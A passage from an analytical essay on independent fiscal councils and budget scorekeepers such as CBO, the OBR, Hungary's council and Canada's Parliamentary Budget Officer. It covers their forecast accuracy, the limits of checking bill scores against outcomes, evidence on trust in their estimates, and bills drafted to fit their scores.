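Government forecasts tend to be too optimistic. In *Over-optimism in forecasts by official budget agencies and its implications* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with later results in 33 countries. On average, budget balances fell short of forecasts by 0.2 per cent of national income one year ahead, 0.8 per cent two years ahead and 1.5 per cent three years ahead. In an economy of $1,000 billion, a government that forecast a balanced budget in three years' time would, on average, run a deficit of $15 billion.

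The bias was larger in booms, when governments assumed that the good times would last. It was also larger in euro countries, which had to keep deficits below 3 per cent of national income. A finance minister can show a deficit under that limit by cutting spending or by forecasting faster growth, and the second is easier. Chile avoided the problem because panels of independent experts supplied the two figures its budget rule depended on, the economy's trend growth and the long-run price of copper. In later work with Jesse Schreger on the euro area, Frankel found less bias where an independent body provided the forecasts.

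Other economists have tested councils more directly, usually with panel data, which cover many countries over many years. They estimate how forecasts or deficits differ when a country has a council, after allowing for factors such as economic growth and existing debt. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues summarise the results. Xavier Debrun and Tidiane Kinda of the International Monetary Fund found in 2014 that only well-designed councils were associated with better budget results. The features that mattered included independence, visibility in public debate, a role in monitoring fiscal rules and a role in producing or assessing forecasts. In a 2018 study of EU countries, Roel Beetsma and co-authors found that councils were associated with more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and better compliance with fiscal rules.

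Later studies found similar results. In 2020, Capraru, Georgescu and Sprincean linked European councils to smaller deficits, and in 2023 to a lower risk of government default. Also in 2023, Beetsma and others linked highly influential councils that produce or evaluate economic forecasts to better budget results. The OECD economist Eddie Casey lists studies that also link councils to lower borrowing costs and a better-informed media debate (Casey (2026), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*).

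These OECD summaries report the direction of the effects but not their size. Frankel's figures at least give an upper limit on what a council could achieve through forecasts alone. Removing all of the average bias would improve the three-year forecast of the budget balance by 1.5 per cent of national income.

Researchers also differ in how firmly they state the results. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues write that councils "lead to" a lower likelihood of default. Cameron, Jacobzone and colleagues (2022) say in *How can independent fiscal institutions support the resilience of public finances?* that research has only "tentatively" associated councils with better forecasts and compliance. The more cautious wording is right, because countries do not adopt councils at random.

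Suppose a thrifty country runs deficits of 1 per cent of national income and its neighbour runs deficits of 4 per cent. If only the thrifty country has a fiscal council, a simple comparison would make the council appear to have lowered the deficit by 3 percentage points, even if it had done nothing. Economists can reduce this problem by comparing each country with its own past, which removes lasting differences such as national habits of thrift. But suppose the thrifty country had just elected a government that cut the deficit from 2 per cent to 1 per cent and founded the council in the same year. Comparing the country with its own past would still make the council appear to have lowered the deficit by 1 point.

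Timing can also distort the comparison, because most councils were founded in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when deficits were unusually high and likely to fall as economies recovered. A council founded then will seem to have reduced deficits unless the comparison includes countries that recovered equally fast without one.

European law partly solves the problem, since it required some governments to create councils whether or not they wanted them. Spain, for example, set one up because of an EU directive. But the directive came with tighter budget rules, and its effects are hard to separate from theirs. Governments also kept considerable choice over how strong to make their councils. A prudent government has less to fear from a strong council, so Debrun and Kinda's finding about good design might partly reflect which governments were willing to accept a strong council.

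Some countries fit the theory badly. Cameron and colleagues point out that Sweden and New Zealand both have a reputation for prudence, yet Sweden's council is small with a very limited mandate, and New Zealand had none. Politicians in both countries may agree so widely on low deficits that a watchdog has little to do. Casey's slides rank fiscal watchdogs on a Fiscal Advocacy Index, which combines independence, analytical focus and communications. Sweden's council is in the lower third and Germany's is near the bottom. A country can therefore have sound public finances and a weak council, though this doesn't make councils useless.

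The evidence on forecasts is more convincing than the evidence on deficits because a fiscal council's effect on a forecast is more direct and easier to see. In 2016 Italy's parliamentary budget office judged the government's economic forecast too optimistic and refused to endorse it. After a parliamentary hearing, the government adopted more cautious assumptions. Deficits also depend on wars, recessions and elections, which a council doesn't control. Neither kind of evidence measures whether legislators believe the figures.

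### Hungary: a council without money

Hungary created a fiscal council in late 2008, while it was negotiating emergency loans from the International Monetary Fund and the European Union. Its first chair was György Kopits, a former IMF economist. Members served nine-year terms, longer than any government's, and a professional staff made its own projections. The council had much of what the OECD would later recommend on leadership and analysis.

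In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in parliament. The council criticised the new government's budget for 2011, and at the end of 2010 parliament took away the money for the council's staff. A new council took over in 2011. It consists of the governor of the central bank, the head of the state audit office and a chair whom the country's president appoints. Its first chair, Zsigmond Járai, had been finance minister in an earlier Fidesz government.

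The new council had more formal power than the old one. Under the constitution that took effect in 2012, parliament needs its consent to pass a budget, a veto that neither CBO nor the OBR has. But it had little capacity to do its own analysis. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues list three staff and a budget of about $456,000 for 2021. A council with so few staff has to take most of the government's figures on trust, which is the problem a council is supposed to solve.

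The old council ended because it lost its funding, which happened because it lacked support across parties. The incoming government had no stake in a body that its opponents had set up under pressure from foreign lenders. Formal independence gave the council no real protection, because its members' long terms were no help once the staff had gone, and a party with two thirds of the seats could change the constitution as well as ordinary laws. A law guaranteeing funding for several years would at least have forced the government to repeal it openly, but probably would not have saved the council.

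### Canada: an office without a head

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer began with much weaker protection than Hungary's council but survived. Parliament created the post in 2006, partly because official forecasts had repeatedly underestimated budget surpluses, the opposite of the bias Frankel found elsewhere. The first officer, Kevin Page, started in 2008. He worked inside the Library of Parliament, and the prime minister could dismiss him at will.

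In its early years the office had disputes over information, money and staff, and with the Library itself, as the OECD recounts in its first review. In 2011 Page estimated that a fleet of F-35 fighter jets would cost about $29 billion, roughly twice the government's figure, partly because he counted 30 years of costs while the government counted 20. He later went to court to get details of departments' spending cuts, but the court dismissed the case in 2013 without ordering their release.

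Page lacked protection from dismissal, secure funding and an enforceable right to information, all of which the OECD soon afterwards included in its principles. He still served his full five-year term and kept publishing estimates that hurt the government that appointed him. Publicity could not get him the information he needed, but it may have protected him from dismissal, since firing him after the F-35 estimate would have looked like an admission that he was right.

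A 2017 reform made the officer independent of the Library and gave the office better access to information and the job of costing election promises. The office still cannot see some detailed tax data. The OECD's review found that the office aligned strongly with the principles, and Canada now ranks first on the Fiscal Advocacy Index.

Even so, the office spent part of 2026 without a head. Yves Giroux's seven-year term ended in September 2025, as the government had known it would since appointing him. With no successor ready, the government made Jason Jacques, a senior member of the office, interim officer for six months. Parliament must approve a permanent officer but not an interim one, and the government can appoint successive interim officers. BNN Bloomberg's *OECD criticizes Ottawa over 'persistent delays' in appointing new budget officer* (2026) reported that the office could not publish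 fiscal analysis if Jacques's term ended with the post vacant. The term ended in early March, and the government had named no one. A government spokesman said the office's work continued under its senior staff, the radio station CJME reported.

Jacques had called the government's budget path "unsustainable" soon after taking over, though he planned to apply for the permanent job. This went against his own interest, because the government he criticised would choose who got it. The opposition Conservatives had wanted him to stay, but in March the government nominated Annette Ryan, a long-serving federal official. It may have preferred her experience in fiscal policy, but the next interim officer could conclude that criticising the government hurts their chances of the permanent job. The OECD recommended cross-party backing for interim appointments and an end to reappointment, which can tempt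 an officer to soften criticism in the hope of a second term.

None of the 22 principles sets a deadline for replacing a departing head. A government can respect the head's fixed term and still silence the office by not appointing a successor when the term ends. The OECD seems to have noticed this gap, since its advice on Northern Ireland is to make new appointments before the old terms expire. CBO's simpler remedy is to let its director stay on until Congress appoints a successor.

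Canada's office had also gone almost two decades without an external evaluation before the 2026 review, which Jacques himself commissioned. Brian Lewis, a former chief economist of Ontario, thought the office had grown too sure of its own analysis. In Lewis (2026), *A New Parliamentary Budget Officer and a Chance for Renewal*, he cited errors in its work on carbon pricing and argued that it had overstated the cost of subsidies for electric-vehicle factories. The office admitted in 2024 that its estimates of the economic effects of a consumer carbon charge had wrongly included those of a separate charge on industry. Lewis wants independent experts to check major reports before publication, even if that delays them. A review against the OECD principles might not catch a mistake like the carbon one, because it mostly examines how an office works, not whether particular estimates are right.

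Ryan was in office by June. In September her office reported that the government's new definitions of investment spending were inconsistent. For example, two similar programmes to help farmers buy equipment were classified differently, one as investment and the other as day-to-day spending, according to Lord (2026), in *Definitions in Ottawa's budget framework are inconsistent*. BNN Bloomberg's *Federal government spending up $331.6 billion under Carney, budget watchdog says* (2026) reported that in November she questioned the government's promise to spend less and invest more. Both findings were against the interest of the government that nominated her, so the long vacancy does not appear to have produced a compliant successor. However, it left parliament without an officer while the government was preparing its first spring fiscal update.

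## How accurate the forecasts have been, and why single scores cannot be verified

A scorekeeper can follow all the OECD's principles and still forecast badly. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice can have about an expert, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publish theirs every year. But those records cover forecasts of the whole budget and contain very little about the scores of the particular bills that legislators vote on.

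### Two measures of error

Suppose a forecaster's deficit estimates alternate between $50 billion too high and $50 billion too low for four years. The mean error is zero because the overestimates and underestimates cancel, but the mean absolute error is $50 billion because it ignores the direction of each error. A second forecaster is $30 billion too high every year, so both measures are $30 billion. The second forecaster is more accurate but always overestimates. A finance ministry deciding how much to keep in reserve should look at the mean absolute error, and a legislator who suspects bias should look at the mean error.

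CBO tests its forecasts mainly on the "budget year", the fiscal year that begins a few months after its spring projections. Open the Books' *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), a critical report from a group that collects government spending records, lists the results of CBO's annual reviews. In the table, a plus sign means CBO's figure was too high.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Spending | Deficit, as a share of national income |
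|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | +0.8% | -0.1% | -0.1% |
| 2020 | -9% | -3% | +0.5% |
| 2021 | -15% | +4% | +3.9% |
| 2022 | -10% | -5% | +0.8% |
| 2023 | +11% | -9% | -3.9% |
| 2024 | -1% | -6% | -1.1% |
| 2025 | -6% | -2% | +0.7% |

For the deficit, the mean error over these seven years is 0.1 per cent of national income, but the mean absolute error is 1.6 per cent. The two worst misses, in 2021 and 2023, were equally large and in opposite directions, so they cancel out in the mean error but dominate the mean absolute error.

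### CBO's record

Those seven years included a pandemic, and the forecasts were less accurate than usual. In its review of fiscal 2025, CBO (2026) used records going back to the 1980s or 1990s and put its long-run mean absolute error at 6 per cent for revenue, 3 per cent for spending and 1.1 per cent of national income for the deficit. Its revenue forecasts were too high about as often as too low. It overestimated the deficit roughly two thirds of the time, but its underestimates tended to be larger, so the mean deficit error was only about 0.2 per cent of national income. An average that small could easily arise by chance over forty years when the typical miss is 1.1 per cent.

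In 2025, revenue was $334 billion higher than CBO had projected in June 2024, and spending was $121 billion higher. More than a third of the revenue error came from tariffs that the Trump administration imposed after the projection. Share prices and company profits also rose more than CBO had expected. Excluding customs duties reduces the error in the projected deficit from 0.7 to 0.3 per cent of national income. CBO still counts the effects of decisions like the tariffs as errors, because they are often hard to separate from everything else.

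The 2023 miss was unusually large. Swagel (2024), in *The Accuracy of CBO's Recent Baseline Projections*, told the House Budget Committee that CBO had underestimated spending by $564 billion and overestimated revenue by $477 billion. The main causes were the Biden administration's later decisions on matters such as student loans and tax deadlines, followed by interest rates. CBO had expected the rate on three-month government debt to average 1.8 per cent, but it averaged 4.8 per cent, a level almost no forecaster had expected.

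An opinion article, RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026), describes CBO's forecasts as "almost always wrong". That is true of any single-number forecast, so the size of the error matters more. The article cites a 9 per cent error in corporate tax receipts for 2025, which is half CBO's long-run average error for that tax. Its other example, a 25 per cent error in 2022, is worse than average.

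In a comparison covering 1992 to 2023, CBO (2024) found that its near-term deficit projections and those of the White House budget office had similar mean errors and mean absolute errors.

Forecasts are less accurate over longer periods. A 2020 CBO review found that revenue forecasts were on average 1.2 per cent too high for the budget year and 5.6 per cent too high for the sixth year. Debt is even harder to project because errors in each year's deficit forecast accumulate.

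### The OBR's record

The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) focuses on the 2024-25 fiscal year. In March 2024, the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in that fiscal year, but it borrowed £152 billion. The forecast was made about a year ahead, and its £65 billion error is more than four times the government's current £15 billion margin against its main fiscal rule.

The OBR divides each error into the effects of new policies, economic surprises, changes in official definitions, and a remainder. New policies, mostly extra money for departments, added about £26 billion to spending. Higher inflation, wages and interest rates added £18 billion to spending and £20 billion to tax receipts, so they had little effect on borrowing. The remainder was the largest part of the error in borrowing, at about £39 billion, because it lowered receipts by £20 billion and raised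 spending by £19 billion. It covers faulty models, mistaken judgements and anything else the OBR could not assign to another cause.

The OBR also compares its forecasts with the median of the outside forecasts that the Treasury collects. The figures below are percentages, and the borrowing figures are shares of national income.

| | Outcome | OBR, one year ahead | Outside median, one year ahead | OBR, two years ahead | Outside median, two years ahead |
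|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing, 2024-25 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Economic growth, 2024 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Inflation, 2024 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The outside median was closer in four of the six comparisons. One year is too little evidence to rank forecasters, and a median has an advantage over a single forecast because individual errors partly cancel out. The OBR must also assume that the government will keep to its stated policies, while private forecasters can guess what it will actually do. Still, these comparisons give no sign that the OBR forecasts more accurately than others. Everyone badly underestimated borrowing.

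The reviews are useful for finding recurring mistakes. After energy prices jumped in 2022, the OBR assumed that knock-on effects on wages and other prices would add 25 per cent to the direct effect on inflation. It later concluded that the figure was closer to 50 per cent and changed its assumption. It also found that it had consistently underestimated receipts from the tax on insurance premiums.

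### Why outcomes cannot test a single score

Good forecasts of the economy do not guarantee good scores. If taxable income in the invented country had been 6 per cent higher than the analysts expected, the score of the tax bill would have been $248 billion instead of $234 billion. Depending on the choice of elasticity, the same score ranged from $95 billion to $300 billion. To test that choice, we would need to know the effect of the bill itself.

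Suppose the baseline forecast for spending on a programme next year, under current law, is $500 billion. A scorekeeper predicts that a new law will reduce it to $450 billion, a saving of $50 billion. The law passes, and spending turns out to be $480 billion. The true saving is the difference between $480 billion and what the government would have spent without the law. Nobody can observe that second amount, and it may not have matched the baseline, so the law did not necessarily save $20 billion.

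| Spending without the law | True saving | Error in the baseline | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $530 billion | $50 billion | $30 billion too low | None |
| $500 billion | $20 billion | None | $30 billion too high |
| $490 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion too high | $40 billion too high |
| $470 billion | None; the law cost $10 billion | $30 billion too high | $60 billion too high |

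Actual spending is $30 billion above the prediction in every row, yet the score ranges from exactly right to wrong about whether the law saved money. An outcome that matches the prediction can also mislead. If spending had been $450 billion, the score would have looked perfect, even if spending without the law would have been only $460 billion.

In its *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for smaller deficits, compares the White House economists' forecasts for the 2025 tax law with later figures. CRFB warns that a match or a miss does not necessarily show how good a projection was, particularly a projection of what a law would do.

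The effect of one law is also small compared with the usual error in the total. A 6 per cent error in 2025 revenue is about $314 billion. The blog post *Hubris in Scorekeeping* argues that taxpayers' reactions to the 2025 tax law could raise roughly $90 billion a year in additional revenue. Even if that estimate is right, it is less than a third of an ordinary year's error, and most bills have far smaller effects.

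The annual reviews also do not separate errors in scores from errors in the baseline. When Congress passes a law after CBO has made its projection, CBO adds the law's official estimate to the projection before comparing it with the outcome. If that estimate was wrong, the mistake becomes part of the projection error. The OBR does much the same. It originally estimated that two cuts in payroll tax would cost £19 billion in 2024-25, and any mistake in that figure is included in the unexplained remainder of its forecast error.

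CBO's *Transparency at CBO* (2026) lists reviews of its budget projections and economic forecasts, but no regular review of its scores. CBO publishes the data and code behind its accuracy figures, so outsiders can recalculate them. The OBR revisits some old costings, and its October 2026 forecast includes an update on selected earlier measures. A revised costing is often a better estimate than the original, but it still relies on an assumption about what would have happened without the measure.

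Many bills never become law, so their scores cannot be compared with outcomes. Clinton's health plan and the 2017 attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act both failed, so nobody will ever know whether CBO scored them correctly, even though both cases helped its reputation. Other estimates go out of date before anyone can test them. CBO had recently projected $3 trillion in tariff revenue over a decade when a Supreme Court ruling in February 2026 forced it to plan a new estimate, according to Bloomberg Government's *CBO Plans New Fiscal Estimates After Trump Cements Tariff Plan* (2026).

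The bills that do pass are a misleading sample. Suppose ten bills would each cost $100 billion. A neutral scorekeeper scores five at $80 billion and five at $120 billion, and Congress passes only those that score below $100 billion. A later check of the five laws will show that each cost $20 billion more than its score, although the scorekeeper's mean error across all ten bills was zero. The problem gets worse when drafters keep revising a bill until its score is low enough, because they are more likely to stop at a version that the scorekeeper has underestimated.

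### Where a partial check was possible

Scores are easiest to check for new programmes with their own entry in the accounts. Spending on such a programme would have been zero without the law, so it matters much less that nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened.

In 2020 Congress created a tax credit for employers who kept paying their staff during the pandemic. The Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) estimated that the credit would stop affecting the budget after 2022. According to Swagel, the credit increased spending by about $50 billion and reduced revenue by about $70 billion in 2023. JCT's estimate of zero for that year was therefore wrong by about $120 billion, whatever else was happening in the economy.

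The Medicare prescription drug benefit, which Congress passed in 2003, was also new, and it cost much less over its first decade than CBO had projected. This was partly because fewer people enrolled than CBO expected, which was a mistake about the law's effects. It also cost less because cheaper versions replaced many popular drugs that lost patent protection. That would have happened without the law, so CBO's mistake there was about the drug market. Supporters of the law also credit competition between insurers, but the total cost does not show how much each cause contributed.

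Two main parts of the Affordable Care Act were subsidies for private insurance bought through new marketplaces and payments to states for opening Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, to more people. Open the Books compares their later costs with what CBO projected in 2014 for the coming decade.

| | Projected in 2014 | Cost from 2014 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace subsidies and a related state programme | Nearly $1,000 billion | $694 billion |
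| Medicaid expansion | $802 billion | $873 billion |
| Both | About $1,800 billion | $1,567 billion |

In most of those years, about half as many people used the marketplaces as CBO had projected. Medicaid cost more than expected, partly because Congress gave states extra money during the pandemic and required them to keep people enrolled. The two errors offset each other, and the combined cost was roughly 13 per cent below the projection. This comparison is rough because the periods may not match exactly. Enrolment figures also don't measure how many people the law insured, since some enrollees would have found insurance without it.

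JCT's score of the energy tax credits in the 2022 budget law is harder to judge. By early 2024, CBO expected developments affecting energy tax provisions, many of them from that law, to add about $400 billion to deficits over ten years. The largest part of the increase came from a proposed rule on vehicle emissions, which would lead more people to buy electric cars and claim the credits. The rest came from faster adoption of the subsidised technologies and from Treasury guidance that was more generous than JCT had assumed. A legislator could fairly object that the law turned out far more expensive than its score, but JCT could reply that it scored the law as it stood, without a rule nobody had yet proposed. The guidance is a clearer error, because Treasury had to issue some and JCT underestimated how generous it would be.

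Even figures in the official accounts can be estimates. The administration recorded $23 billion less in savings from the student loan changes in the 2025 tax and spending law than CBO had forecast. But the administration's figure depends on its own forecast of what borrowers will repay, so the gap may reflect an error in either forecast.

The OBR had a similar difficulty with the October 2024 Budget. Some analysts had argued that the OBR underestimated how much the extra public spending would boost the economy. In 2026 the OBR looked at growth in 2025 and concluded that its assumptions were unlikely to have been too low. That is a reasonable first reading, but an unrelated slowdown could have hidden a larger boost.

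### The case against CBO's big scores

Open the Books argues that CBO's routine forecasts have been generally reliable, while its scores of expensive landmark laws have been "far off the mark". If this is right, a respectable record on the whole budget hides bad estimates in the cases that matter most. The claim is plausible because a landmark law often creates something new, so analysts have little past behaviour to learn from. The employer tax credit and the energy credits support the claim, although JCT made the original estimates for both.

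Open the Books discusses four laws, and most of its main comparisons are weaker than they look.

| Law | First figure | Later figure | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | $788 billion cost | $1,760 billion cost | No: different years, and net against gross cost |
| Economic stimulus, 2009 | $787 billion cost | About $840 billion cost | Yes, and the figures are 7 per cent apart |
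| Child tax credit, 2021 | $109 billion cost | $185 billion cost | No: the second figure is for extending the credit |
| Energy and health law, 2022 | $238 billion saving | $300 billion cost | Partly: different years, and a later rule raised the cost |

The first comparison is the most prominent, and Open the Books calls it a trillion-dollar miss. The $788 billion figure covers 2010 to 2019, and the $1,760 billion figure covers 2012 to 2022. Since the main provisions began in 2014, the first period includes six years of full operation and the second includes nine. A programme that cost $100 billion a year from 2014 would cost $600 billion in the first period and $900 billion in the second, with no forecasting error. Open the Books mentions the three additional years but still presents the difference as an error. The first figure also subtracts penalties and other receipts, which the second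 does not.

The stimulus estimate was good by CBO's usual standards, but Open the Books found a larger miss within it. CBO expected a $25 weekly addition to unemployment benefits to cost $39 billion and later put the cost at $64 billion. That cost depends heavily on how many people are out of work, so the recession may explain more of the miss than CBO's way of scoring benefits does.

All four main comparisons set one estimate against another, which can show that CBO revised its estimates but not what the laws did. The stimulus comparison comes closer to measuring the outcome, because most of the money had been spent by 2015. Open the Books also suggests that CBO favours Democratic policies, but all four laws were Democratic. To show a partisan lean, it would have needed to examine Republican laws the same way and find errors in the other direction. Its own figures include an error that hurt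 Democrats, since the marketplace subsidies cost about $300 billion less than CBO projected in 2014.

The Daily Caller News Foundation did not convey the more careful half of the report accurately. It told readers that the average error in CBO's projections was 6 per cent, but that figure is for revenue alone, and the average error for spending is half as large.

### Could accuracy explain the trust?

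Republicans in Congress began to trust CBO after it criticised Carter's energy plan in 1977, when the agency was two years old. CBO's published record of budget errors begins with projections for 1983, so Republicans cannot have been relying on it.

Accuracy also doesn't explain why Congress would prefer CBO's figures to the president's, since the two have had similar errors in near-term deficit forecasts. Fear of a competing CBO estimate may make the White House's forecasts more accurate, but a legislator who looked only at the two records would have little reason to prefer either.

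A scorekeeper with a good record could still be honest about small matters and cheat on large ones for partisan reasons. If it understated the cost of a favoured tax bill by $20 billion a year, that would add about 0.4 percentage points to the error in total revenue, which is normally 6 per cent, so no annual review would reveal it.

Accuracy probably matters more for keeping trust than for winning it. The British Treasury's reputation suffered before 2010 because its errors were repeatedly in the same direction. CBO's errors have been large but not strongly biased in either direction, so its critics have never been able to point to a similar record. When CBO missed the 2023 deficit by 3.9 per cent of national income, the House Budget Committee asked Swagel to explain. He could show that much of the error came from decisions the administration made after the forecast, but he had no comparable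 way to show that CBO's scores were right.

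## How legislators and the public use the numbers

Legislators who quote a score may believe it, or they may quote it because it helps their side, and hardly anyone has asked them which. Researchers have surveyed congressional staff about whom they trust and tested how voters respond to estimates from different sources, but few of these studies mention a budget office. The bills are better evidence, because their drafters often work hard to get a particular score.

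### Whom congressional staff trust and consult

The Public Affairs Council's *Surround Sound* (2019) reports a survey of 87 congressional staff and 86 federal employees. Ninety per cent of them trusted the Government Accountability Office and 88 per cent trusted the Congressional Research Service. The published results leave out the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), do not split trust by party and give no response rate. Most respondents also trusted trade associations (80 per cent), think tanks (79 per cent) and lobbyists (61 per cent). Staff members commit themselves to very little by saying they trust a source, and their answers don't show whether they would accept an estimate that hurt their party.

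Fagan and McGee (2020), in *Problem Solving and the Demand for Expert Information in Congress*, studied the reports that members privately requested from the Congressional Research Service between 1997 and 2017. They found strong evidence that members turn to experts when the public becomes more concerned about an issue. Because the requests are private, a member gains little by making one for show, though she may still want the report mainly to argue for a position she already holds.

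Public hearings look more partisan. In *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks*, Fagan compared the number of witnesses from six large think tanks, three aligned with each party, with the number from Congress's own analytical agencies. Think tank witnesses multiplied after Congress cut the agencies' budgets in the mid-1990s and increased again after further cuts in the 2000s. Committees call them most often on the issues that divide the parties most. Fagan attributes the increase to the cuts, but the parties were also moving apart in those years, which could have led committees to seek friendlier witnesses anyway. Even when think tanks testify about a bill, they cannot supply its official estimate.

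Two experiments have tested how people inside legislatures respond to information. *More than Mere Access* (Furnas, LaPira and colleagues, 2023) gave 436 congressional staff a description of a petitioner's request, varying who was asking, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. In the other experiment, a researcher interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* briefed about 75 state legislators on real bills. Each legislator heard four of 16 prepared briefings, chosen at random, so those who had heard a briefing could be compared with those who had not. As the title suggests, the information had some influence. Neither experiment tested trust in an official scorekeeper, because the evidence in the first came with a petitioner's request and the researcher in the second was working for a group of fellow legislators.

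### What experiments show about voters

In *How Do Different Sources of Policy Analysis Affect Policy Preferences?*, Jacobsen asked 1,443 Americans in February 2017 to choose between pairs of policies, such as a carbon tax and a biofuel standard. A control group heard nothing about cost. The others heard that research had found one option more cost-effective, and Jacobsen varied the kind of organisation that had supposedly done it.

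| Source of the research | Share choosing the "more cost-effective" option |
|---|---|
| No research | 43% |
| Conservative organisation | 47% |
| Liberal organisation | 49% |
| Nonpartisan organisation | 55% |

The same finding changed opinion two to three times as much when it came from a nonpartisan organisation. Liberals, moderates and conservatives all responded to research from the nonpartisan organisation, but people tended to ignore research from the other side's organisation.

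Jacobsen told participants that the organisation was neutral, and no politician contradicted him, whereas CBO has to convince people of its neutrality while party leaders deny it. The participants were online workers who gave their opinions minutes after reading the research. Voters usually have much more time to forget what they read.

*The impact of fiscal councils on public perception* (Morda, Zeman and Klement, 2024) reports an experiment in the Czech Republic in December 2022. In it, 900 people read a warning that public debt would eventually force drastic cuts to pensions and healthcare. One group read that the warning came from the country's fiscal council, another that it came from "some economists", and a third saw no source. Naming the council had no detectable effect on how credible people found the warning (p = 0.899, meaning that chance alone would usually produce a difference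 at least as large) or on their willingness to pay extra tax.

However, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. If half of the people who saw no source found the warning credible, the share among those who saw the council's name could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 58 per cent. The upper end would be a gain of 8 percentage points, equal to the gap between Jacobsen's nonpartisan and conservative organisations. Many participants may also have already made up their minds. About 89 per cent thought the debt problem was worse in 2021 than in 2013, although debt had fallen slightly as a share of national income.

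Some voters seem to weigh a source's motives. Alt, Lassen and Marshall (2016), in *Credible sources and sophisticated voters*, gave Danish voters an unemployment forecast from the central bank, the government or the main opposition party. Politically sophisticated voters considered how credible the source was and how much the forecast would hurt it politically. People who give extra weight to a finding that goes against its source's interest reason the same way. Legislators probably do so too, since they follow politics more closely than almost any voter, but the experiment did not include them.

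Estimates can also change opinions about a bill on which the parties have already taken sides. In June 2025, Hacker and Sullivan surveyed 4,500 Americans and showed some of them estimates of who would gain and lose from the Republican tax and spending bill. Among those who saw no estimates, opponents outnumbered supporters by two to one. Among those who saw the combined effects of the tax and spending cuts, the ratio was more than seven to one and only 11 per cent supported the bill, according to *Americans Informed About the Distributional Effects of Republicans' Budget Bill*. The estimates covered household incomes rather than the deficit, and people may care much more about incomes.

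Researchers disagree about how much such information sways people who are loyal to a party. Chong and Mullinix (2019) found that Americans rely less on party labels when they learn what a policy would do. *Passing the Partisan Filter* (Juergens and Gechert 2025) found that party preference dominated Germans' opinions on public finances, and that campaign arguments for cutting deficits or investing more had no relevant effect on average. Both results may be right, because a campaign argument contains less new information than an estimate of a policy's effects. None of these experiments had people choose between a named scorekeeper's estimate and a party leader's claim that it was wrong, as voters had to in 2025.

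### Writing a bill to fit its score

Lisa Bressman and Abbe Gluck surveyed 137 congressional drafters and found that they routinely change a bill's text to meet a budget target. One drafter, quoted by Sarin, told them, "In tax and spending programs you live and die by the score." Some of these changes lower a bill's cost by making the bill do less, while others mainly change which years the costs fall in.

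The simplest way to lower a bill's official cost is to give parts of it an expiry date. In 2017 congressional Republicans had allowed themselves tax cuts costing up to $1,500 billion over ten years. A tax cut that added to deficits after that would have needed 60 votes in the Senate. They made the cut in the corporate tax rate permanent but set most of the cuts for individuals to expire after 2025, though few Republicans wanted those cuts to end. The official estimate was $1,456 billion, 3 per cent below the limit.

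Democrats did something similar in 2021. Their Build Back Better bill extended a larger child tax credit for only one year, at a cost of about $185 billion, when ten years would have cost roughly $1.6 trillion. At Republicans' request, CBO estimated that the whole bill would add $3 trillion to deficits over ten years if its temporary programmes became permanent, compared with about $0.2 trillion as written. Joe Manchin, the Democratic senator whose vote the party needed, accused his colleagues of hiding the real cost and refused to support the bill. He had other objections, such as inflation, so the $3 trillion estimate may not have decided his vote.

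Delaying a programme's benefits has a similar effect on the score. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a voluntary insurance scheme for long-term care, called CLASS, in which people had to pay premiums for five years before they could claim. Suppose members pay $10 billion a year from the start, and claims cost $14 billion a year from the sixth year. A ten-year estimate would show a surplus of $30 billion, even though claims exceed premiums by $4 billion a year from the sixth year.

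| | Premiums | Claims | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 10 | $100 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion saving |
| Years 11 to 20 | $100 billion | $140 billion | $40 billion cost |

The scheme loses $4 billion in every year of normal operation, yet its official score is a saving. CBO estimated that the real scheme, CLASS, would reduce deficits by about $70 billion in its first decade, roughly half of the $143 billion saving for the whole health package. It also warned that CLASS would eventually add to deficits. The score may not have been the reason for the waiting period, which also stops people from joining only when they need care. But the resulting saving helped Democrats meet President Obama's promise that the law would not add to the deficit. His administration abandoned CLASS in 2011 because it could not find a way to make the scheme pay for itself, and Congress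 later repealed it.

Congress can also move a payment from one fiscal year to another. The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October, and in 2001 Congress let companies pay a tax instalment on that day instead of in mid-September. This moved about $33 billion of revenue into the next fiscal year without changing how much tax the companies owed.

CBO's analysts can see what the drafters are doing and often describe it in the estimate, but they still have to score the bill as written.

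### The 2025 change of baseline

By 2025 the individual tax cuts of 2017 were about to expire, and Republicans wanted to make them permanent. Measured against current law, the usual baseline, this would cost trillions of dollars and add to deficits after the tenth year, so it would need 60 Senate votes. Lindsey Graham, the Republican chair of the Senate Budget Committee, instead used a current-policy baseline, which assumed that the tax cuts would continue, so extending them counted as costing almost nothing.

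In late June, CBO estimated that the Senate bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years relative to current law, and reduce them by about $0.5 trillion relative to the Senate's baseline. Both estimates implied the same future debt. The $3.8 trillion difference was almost entirely the cost of continuing the tax cuts.

Republicans argued that keeping tax rates where they are is not a tax cut, and that people would notice a tax increase if the rates expired. They also complained of a double standard, because CBO's ordinary baseline assumes that some large spending programmes, such as food assistance, will continue after their legal authority expires. They pointed out that the Obama White House had used a current-policy baseline in its 2012 negotiations over earlier tax cuts. They said the Congressional Budget Act let the Budget Committee's chair decide which estimates to use,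 so the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, did not need to approve the choice. The Senate backed Graham 53 to 47, along party lines.

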